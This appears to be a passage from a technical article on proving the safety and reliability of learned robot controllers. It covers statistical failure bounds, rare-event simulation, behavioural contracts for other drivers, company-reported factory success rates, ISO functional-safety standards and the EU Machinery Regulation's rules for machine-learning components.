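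These results are useful for neural networks that work from camera images, about which other theories prove very little. But the bound requires at least as much data as ordinary testing. Even for a policy that never failed in training and had a KL of zero, a tighter version of the bound would require about 13 million environments to reach 10⁻⁶.

The method assumes that the training environments and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A thousand kitchens in one city don't meet this condition if the robot will work in another country, though Majumdar and colleagues describe an extension for environments from a different distribution. The method also requires calculating the policy's performance in each training environment, normally by simulation, so the guarantee applies to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate.

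### Guarantees from simulated rollouts

A simulator can easily run 3 million rollouts. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses simulated rollouts to set limits on a robot's failure probability and costs, and these limits don't depend on how complicated the robot is. The limit on the failure probability is analogous to the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact formula that gives the 3/n rule when there are no failures. The other limits apply to the average cost of a rollout, the cost that only a chosen share of rollouts exceeds, and the average cost of that worst share.

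Testing several policies and choosing one that never failed can make the chosen policy look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten policies, each with a true failure rate of 3%, for 100 rollouts each. Each policy has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 39%. If the developer picks that policy and applies the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate after n rollouts without failure, they will wrongly conclude that it fails less than 3% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the accepted error of 5% by the number of candidates, which for ten policies raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

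All these limits assume that the rollouts are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real robot's behaviour exactly, including its randomness. Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence is lost when the simulator is inexact, and how to widen a bound to allow for a stated mismatch. If the probability of any outcome can differ by up to 1 percentage point between simulation and reality, a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁶ shows only that the real rate is below about 1%. In the disturbance tests on VLAs, simulated and real success rates differed by tens of percentage points.

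Vincent and colleagues point out that the rollouts can also come from a physical robot. This removes the doubt about the simulator but again requires the 3.8 years of testing.

### Rare-event simulation

Engineers in other fields often need to estimate probabilities far below one in a million, and have developed ways to do so with few simulations. One of these, importance sampling, makes failures more common in simulation than in reality. It corrects for this by weighting each simulated failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability density of the disturbance x and q(x) is its density in the simulation.

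Suppose a robot fails when a Gaussian sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary simulation would need about 350 million runs to estimate that probability to within 10%. If the simulator instead draws errors centred on five standard deviations, half the runs fail, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

Splitting is an alternative when the designer doesn't know which disturbances cause failure. The software runs 1,000 rollouts, keeps the 10% that came closest to an accident, and starts new rollouts from the points they reached. After six such stages, the estimated probability of getting that close to an accident is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, using only about 6,000 rollouts.

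Both techniques save computation but require the right probabilities for the disturbances. If the standard deviation of the sensor error is 10% larger than the designer assumed, the true failure probability in the example is nearly ten times as high. Importance sampling based on the designer's assumption would still give a precise estimate, but it would be wrong. It can also miss a second cause of failure that the altered simulation hardly ever produces.

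Rare-event simulation is therefore most convincing for hardware faults and sensor noise, which engineers can measure separately and in large numbers. It is much less convincing for the behaviour of other drivers, because it requires an accurate estimate of how often people swerve, and Cheng found that the models get this frequency wrong.

### Giving other people duties

Cheng proposes that we stop treating human behaviour as purely random. In his example, two cars approaching each other each choose one of three manoeuvres, and they crash if they choose the same one. If other drivers in past data sometimes take either of the two faster options, a robot that plans for every likely choice always has to take the slowest. People avoid this problem because they expect each other to follow certain rules.

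He writes these expectations down as assume-guarantee contracts. An assume-guarantee contract states what one party may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. Each driver has one of four intentions towards the robot, and the intention determines which actions the robot has to allow for:

- **Distracted:** the expected actions, defined as the smallest set that is more likely than not to contain the driver's next action.
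- **Yielding:** reasonable actions that make room for the robot.
- **Aggressive:** all reasonable actions, which in Cheng's simulations meant the smallest set with a probability above 90%.
- **Adversarial:** everything that is physically possible.

Drivers may change their intention at any time, but they must reveal the change before it becomes dangerous. The action that reveals it must not cause a collision, whatever the other driver could reasonably be doing. For example, a driver may start to push into the robot's lane while there is still room to react, but may not pretend to yield and then accelerate into the robot. The robot keeps track of every intention that fits what it has seen, and plans a path that avoids a collision under any action those intentions allow. If no such path exists, it brakes.

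Cheng proves that, with probability 1 − δ, another driver can collide with the robot only by breaking the contract, where δ reflects the chance that the recorded data were unrepresentative. The robot then has to learn only what counts as expected and reasonable, rather than predict one-in-100-million manoeuvres, and ordinary amounts of data may be enough for that.

The proof assumes that the recordings are independent samples of human driving, that the robot observes all positions and speeds perfectly, and that every driver is distracted or yielding when the robot first sees them. It also assumes that braking is always safe, which isn't true with a truck close behind, or for a humanoid that can't stop in the middle of a step.

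Cheng tested the method in 100 simulated motorway trials with two to nine cars. There were no collisions, and the cars reached their target lanes more than 90% of the time. Zero collisions in 100 trials rules out only collision rates above about 3% per trial, by the 3/n rule. All the cars ran Cheng's planner, so they kept to the contract by design. He also left out the probabilistic margins on the learned sets, and lists tests with human drivers as future work.

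The main objection is that safety may still depend on a rare event, which is now a driver breaking the contract. If drivers break it once in 100,000 two-second periods and one breach in ten causes a crash, the robot crashes once in a million periods, or about every 23 days of continuous driving. A developer would again have to count rare events to learn how often drivers break it. Cheng replies that guaranteed safety at all times may be too much to ask among unpredictable people, and that a collision is easier to accept when someone can identify the broken rule than when the explanation is bad luck.

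That reply makes sense on a motorway, where drivers have licences, signals and traffic law. An investigator can also check a recording for a breach of the rules, but can't use one to confirm that a probability of 10⁻⁸ was correct. In a home, however, a toddler who runs at a robot carrying hot soup hasn't agreed to any rules and gives little warning. The designer would have to assume the child might do anything physically possible, so the robot would have to slow down or stop whenever the child came near.

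## What deployed robots achieve and what safety rules demand

Much of the first regular use of learned controllers has been in factories, warehouses and laundries. A factory can keep children and most adults away from its robots, whereas a home robot has to allow for toddlers. Several companies have now published records of whole shifts at such sites. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which rarely explain exactly what they counted as a success.

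### Xiaomi's nut-loading robots

In March 2026 two humanoid robots spent three hours placing self-tapping nuts on fixtures in the electric-car factory of the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi. Other equipment then tightened the nuts into floor components, according to Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task*. Xiaomi reported a success rate of 90.2%. The company's president, Lu Weibing, said the robots kept up with the line, which finishes a car every 76 seconds, but compared them to interns, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026).

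Three hours contain about 142 cycles of 76 seconds. If Xiaomi counted each cycle once, the robots failed about 14 times, which is consistent with a true success rate between 84% and 94%.

Xiaomi reported a 98% success rate for the same station in July, including in its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports the company's statement that this is one percentage point below the rate for human workers. The failure rate therefore fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months.

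Nobody outside Xiaomi has checked the figure. Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that it is unknown how many cycles the robots ran, what counted as an error, and whether the figure allows for rework or human help. If the July test also lasted three hours, the robots failed about three times, and their true success rate could be between 94% and 99.6%. The improvement since March would probably still be real, but the one-point gap between the robots and human workers could be due to chance.

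Xiaomi's robots also succeeded 90% of the time at each of two new tasks, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding empty parts boxes. The panels bend and catch on their containers, so the robot uses force sensors to detect when a panel is stuck, then changes position and tries again (Chip.pl, 2026).

### Figure's robots at BMW

In 2025 the humanoid maker Figure ran a longer trial with two robots at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). In each cycle, a Figure 02 robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a fixture with a tolerance of 5 mm, and conventional robots then welded them.

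Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. It also lists three targets:

- **Cycle time:** 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- **Placement:** all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift.
- **Interventions:** no shift in which a person has to pause or reset the robot.

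Figure doesn't report whether the robots met any of them. BMW Group, the customer, gives the same totals, which supports the claim that the robots did this much work. But BMW didn't publish a success rate either, and it calls the project a pilot.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of operation. At the target of 84 seconds, the robots could have completed about 53,600 cycles in the same time. They may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, recovering from errors or working more slowly than planned, but the published figures don't distinguish between these. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that car makers hardly ever publish comparable cycle times for people, so the pilot is better evidence of endurance than of competitive speed.

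The placement and intervention targets are also harder to reconcile than they look. A ten-hour shift has room for 429 cycles of 84 seconds, so a placement rate of 99% allows four failed loads. The robot can fail four times without an intervention only if it corrects its own mistakes or a person corrects them without pausing it.

The scale of Figure AI's project at BMW was in dispute before it ended. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had spoken of a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations". Del Rey (2025) examined his claims for Fortune in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*. According to EVXL's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025), the investigation found a more modest operation. The later totals show that the robots did months of real work, but two robots doing one task fall far short of Adcock's description.

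BMW has since started a second project with the newer Figure 03. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This tests the policy harder than loading sheet metal because the parts shift and hide one another. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls it a first demonstration and gives no success rate.

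### Laundry and order packing

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence let two customers describe their own results. One of them, Weave, folds laundry for paying customers, including at a laundromat in San Francisco, and counts how often its remote staff have to step in before the clothes are presentable. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in pretraining, interventions per load fell by 50% and sequences of repeated missed grasps fell by 42%.

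Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, presented an unbroken recording of a full shift in which the robot worked with 96.4% autonomy. Weave defines autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra uses the same definition, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They could have stepped in about 35 times for half a minute each, or three or four times for five minutes each. Autonomy therefore measures how much work operators have to do, but not how often the robot needs their help.

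Both companies sell services based on these models, and Ultra's figure covers one shift that the company chose to show. Still, the robots handled real orders and laundry, which vary far more than nuts or sheet metal.

### Speed and the choice of measure

A robot can have a high success rate and still work much more slowly than a person. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts at the Chinese bearing manufacturer ZhaoFeng with a success rate above 98%. Each cycle takes the robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. After a year, the robots had worked about 1,000 hours and handled about 60,000 parts. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each worked an average of only about 67 hours.

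The robot maker AgiBot livestreamed its G2 robots working for more than 64 hours on a line that produced 17,625 tablets. It claimed that 99.99% of their 64,828 operations succeeded, which would mean six or seven failures. Chip.pl warns against comparing this rate with Xiaomi's 98%, because the tasks and counting methods differ and each operation was only part of the work on a tablet.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that includes speed. It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. If the benchmark is a skilled worker who takes 15 seconds for a task, a robot that takes 37.5 seconds has an output ratio of 0.4, so eight autonomous hours count as 3.2. The measure improves on a success rate alone, but it leaves out the hours people spend helping the robots.

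### How much each site suited the robot

Factories and robot companies removed much of the uncertainty before the robots started work. Xiaomi's robots receive nuts from an automatic feeder, according to Canal Carro's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robotics 0*. BMW chose its body shop for its robots because automation there was already advanced, and transport robots delivered nearly all the parts. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

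| Work | What the site provided | What the robot still had to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Loading nuts, Xiaomi | Feeder, fixtures, automatic tightening | Gripping and placing nuts at the pace of the line |
| Loading sheet metal, BMW | Delivered parts, fixed welding fixture, barriers | Walking, gripping, placing within 5 mm |
| Loading bearing parts, ZhaoFeng | One station per robot, more than ten known types of part | Oil on the floor, changing light, people passing |
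| Packing orders, Ultra | Existing workstation, remote staff | Varied products, soft packaging, other machines |
| Folding laundry, Weave | Remote staff | Clothes of many sizes, shapes and fabrics |

The factory tasks in the first three rows varied little and had results that were easy to check, much like the cube and bin tasks of 2018 and 2019. Laundry and orders vary more, and the two companies handling them rely on remote staff. Even at ZhaoFeng, the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

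Xiaomi's success rates are much lower than 98% on tasks with less preparation. According to Christa, its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 leads RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with a 57.4% success rate. Figure's Helix 2.5 achieved a similar 56% in unfamiliar homes. The models and tests differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the factory success is due to the site, but it is a good reason not to expect 98% elsewhere.

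### What a percentage point costs

An eight-hour shift has room for about 379 cycles of 76 seconds each. At a 98% success rate, Xiaomi's robots would fail in about eight of them, while its workers, at 99%, would fail in about four.

The cost also depends on how long each recovery takes. The table shows how much recovery time 379 cycles require in total.

| Success rate | Failures in 379 cycles | Recovery in 30 seconds | Recovery in 5 minutes |
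|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 37 | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 98% | 7.6 | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3.8 | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 11 seconds | 2 minutes |

A robot with a 98% success rate and 30-second recoveries loses less time to failures than one with a 99% success rate and five-minute recoveries. Cutting the recovery time from five minutes to 30 seconds saves as much time as cutting failures by 90%, and it may be much easier. A developer can shorten recoveries by teaching the robot to put a dropped nut aside and take another, or by letting a remote operator correct the grip.

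On an assembly line, a stopped robot can also hold up the stations after it. Factories often keep a few finished parts between stations so that the rest of the line can continue, but after a five-minute stop the robot must work faster than the line to replace them. With a success rate of 98%, it loses an average of 6 seconds per cycle (2% of 300 seconds), so it must finish a normal cycle in 70 seconds to supply a line that needs a part every 76.

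At the same success rate, a robot with shorter cycles fails more often per hour. The Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a planning form for humanoid deployments, contains a sample entry in which a robot connects batteries to test plugs that carry several hundred volts. The entry specifies a success rate of at least 99% and a cycle of at most 15 seconds. A robot that exactly met both requirements would run 1,920 cycles in eight hours and fail in about 19 of them.

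These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. If a robot leaves out a nut and nobody notices until the car is finished, the repair may take much longer than five minutes. A station's success rate is therefore incomplete without the share of failures that the station detects.

### Policy failures and hardware failures

A robot can also stop because a part breaks. Engineers describe hardware by its mean time between failures (the average working time before a breakdown) and its mean time to repair. Suppose a robot's forearm breaks every 250 hours and takes four hours to replace. The robot then loses 1.6% of its time, or about eight minutes per shift on average. If the factory can bring in a spare robot in 15 minutes, the loss falls to about half a minute per shift.

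The forearm failed more often than any other hardware in Figure's BMW project, and more training data would not have fixed its design. The parts for moving the wrist in three directions had to fit into a small space that got hot, along with a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, the company removed this board and its moving cables and connected the motor controllers directly to the computer.

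Retrying solves many policy failures, but it can't fix a broken cable and can add to the damage. Policy and hardware failures still affect each other, because a policy's jerky movements wear out the joints and worn joints make its errors more likely.

Developers need to record success per task and mean time between failures separately, but few publish both. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, lists them separately and says both are improving, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), but the company has published figures only for success. Figure describes its hardware failures as minimal without giving a number.

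### How engineers rate a safety function

These success rates do not measure the danger to people, which engineers address through functional safety, the discipline of making sure that safety functions work when needed. A safety function has a trigger and a response, such as "if the gate opens, the robot stops". The international standard ISO 13849-1 sorts these functions into performance levels a to e by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

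| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The times in the last column assume continuous operation. Performance level d is a common requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots. Confirming it by observation would take centuries, so designers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches, relays and circuits, how these are connected, and the share of faults that self-tests detect.

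Suppose a stop function has two redundant circuits, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test every eight hours finds any fault. If the circuits fail independently, a simplified calculation shows that both fail within the same eight hours about once in a billion hours. But if 2% of the faults disable both circuits at once, for example through a shared power supply, the rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in five million hours. This puts the function in the range of level d instead of well beyond level e. Shared causes limit the benefit of redundancy here, as fog does for Cheng's laser scanner and cameras.

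Task failures and dangerous failures are different events, so their rates are not directly comparable, even though a robot that succeeds 98% of the time at 76 seconds per cycle fails about once an hour, a million times the upper limit on dangerous failures for level d. A failed task usually means a dropped nut, whereas a dangerous failure means that the protection will not work if someone steps in front of the robot. A dangerous failure may go unnoticed and hurt nobody if the gate stays shut until the next test.

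Besides a low enough failure rate, a performance level under ISO 13849-1 requires measures against systematic faults, such as a software error that occurs every time a certain input arrives. A policy that dropped a nut only once in ten million hours would therefore not automatically reach level d.

Cheng's safety threshold is closer to a rate of harm, but it is set per two-second period. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ per period allows 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ violations per hour. This rate is higher than level d allows, but it counts actual breaches of the safe distance, whereas level d counts dangerous failures, each of which only removes one layer of protection.

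### How protection lets an unreliable policy work

If a fence keeps people out of reach, the arm can swing in the wrong direction without hitting anyone. An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The stop signal bypasses the neural network, so its reliability doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. The fence and interlock do little to improve the robot's work, and a bad policy will still drop parts and damage equipment.

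IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- **Category 0:** cut the power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on.

Where there is no fence, sensors can measure how close a person is and stop the robot in time. ISO 13855, which covers where to place protective equipment, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot's hand moves at 1.5 m/s and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 m in that half second and the hand 0.45 m, so the sensors must trigger the stop while they are at least 1.25 m apart. The designer must also add margins for measurement errors and the person's outstretched arm.

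At 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, the robot needs only about 30 cm before those margins are added. But if its hand travels 10 m in each cycle, the slower speed adds about 33 seconds. In a 76-second cycle, that could lose more time than all the failures of a robot that succeeds 98% of the time and takes five minutes to recover from each failure.

A robot may touch people if the contact is gentle enough. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists suggested force limits for each part of the body. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand caught between the robot and a surface, and 65 newtons for the face. The force depends on the robot's speed, its moving mass and the shape of the object it holds. A robot that can safely bump someone with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife or sheet metal.

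Safety barriers can also lengthen recovery. If a part jams behind a fence, someone has to stop the robot, open the gate, clear the jam, leave and restart the robot. This causes a lot of downtime if a policy needs it eight times a shift. People rarely have to go inside if the policy can retry on its own or get help remotely.

### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. This division matters for learned controllers because the same arm can be safe when handling a cardboard box but unsafe when handling a glass panel.

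The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d and a two-channel structure for safety functions. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual functions more explicitly. It also includes the guidance on working near people from ISO/TS 15066 and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It uses the term "collaborative application" rather than "collaborative robot" because no robot is safe beside people in every use.

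ISO 10218 covers robots in industrial use, so it doesn't apply to a robot that folds laundry in a home. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is closer to that case. A manufacturer therefore can't use a factory assessment to prove that the same machine is safe in a home.

A category 0 stop, which is usually safe for a fixed arm with brakes, makes a balancing robot fall over. A robot 1.7 m tall can fall in any direction, so even without outstretched arms it endangers a circle of about 9 square metres. A category 2 stop keeps the motors powered, but it is safe only if the balance controller keeps working. That controller, which may be a learned policy, therefore becomes part of the safety function.

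ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability. Manufacturers can't claim to meet the standard until it is finished, but they can assess the risks themselves, using existing standards where these fit. The simplest solution is to keep people away, as with BMW's partitions. But having to fence off a humanoid weakens the main argument for using one, which is that it can work in places built for people.

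### European law from January 2027

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January).

Manufacturers can assess for themselves whether most machines meet the law. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists exceptions, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. An independent organisation called a notified body must take part in assessing these products, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard.

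Whether the Annex I rule applies to a network depends on the network's function. If a VLA controls a robot that loads nuts behind a conventional fence and interlock, the VLA doesn't perform a safety function, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If the manufacturer replaced the interlock with a neural network that recognises people in camera images and stops the robot, that network would perform a safety function.

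The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include networks that learned their behaviour in training and no longer change. Most networks that a cautious manufacturer would use for safety don't change after training, so the number of products that need outside assessment depends on which reading applies.

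Annex III sets requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves or that work with some autonomy, whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. The control system must not let the machine go beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year. The risk assessment must also cover the changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends.

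That last requirement suits a robot that improves in planned steps better than one that can learn anything its owner shows it. Under the regulation, a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk can count as a substantial modification. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A warehouse that retrains its robots on its own data would have to check whether the retraining counts as one.

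### Whether learned components can be certified

Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can certify a neural network for a safety function. Conventional assessment begins with a precise specification and traces each requirement to the design, the code and a test. Nobody can write a precise specification of what a person looks like to a camera, and no individual weight in a network corresponds to the requirement "detect someone who is kneeling". The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the general standard for safety software, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four integrity levels.

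It is hard to show by testing alone that a person detector is reliable enough. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that it has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour takes 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot running continuously. A second network is not a reliable backup, because two networks trained on similar images may both miss the same person, such as someone kneeling.

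People who think certification is possible reply that assessors judge conventional software by reviewing how developers specified, built and checked it, not by counting failures. They argue that assessors could review training data, test coverage and monitoring in the same way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, takes this approach by sorting AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class and, with additional methods, for the second. No known methods are enough for the third. The EU regulation also sets out a procedure for assessing learned safety components, which implies that some can pass.

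The reply is reasonable for a component with a narrow job, such as detecting people in a fixed area with known lighting. A developer can list the relevant conditions, such as posture, clothing and distance, and collect test cases for each. The reply is much weaker for a VLA that controls a whole robot in changing surroundings, because nobody can list all the conditions or define the correct action in each.

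A factory can also use a learned detector without certifying it. The network detects people approaching the robot and slows it down early, while a certified scanner stops it if anybody comes too close. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot, and if the network raises a false alarm, the factory loses a few seconds. This works for a fixed arm because slowing down is safe. It doesn't help where the certified sensor can't make the necessary distinction, as when a home robot has to hand a cup to an adult but keep it away from a child.
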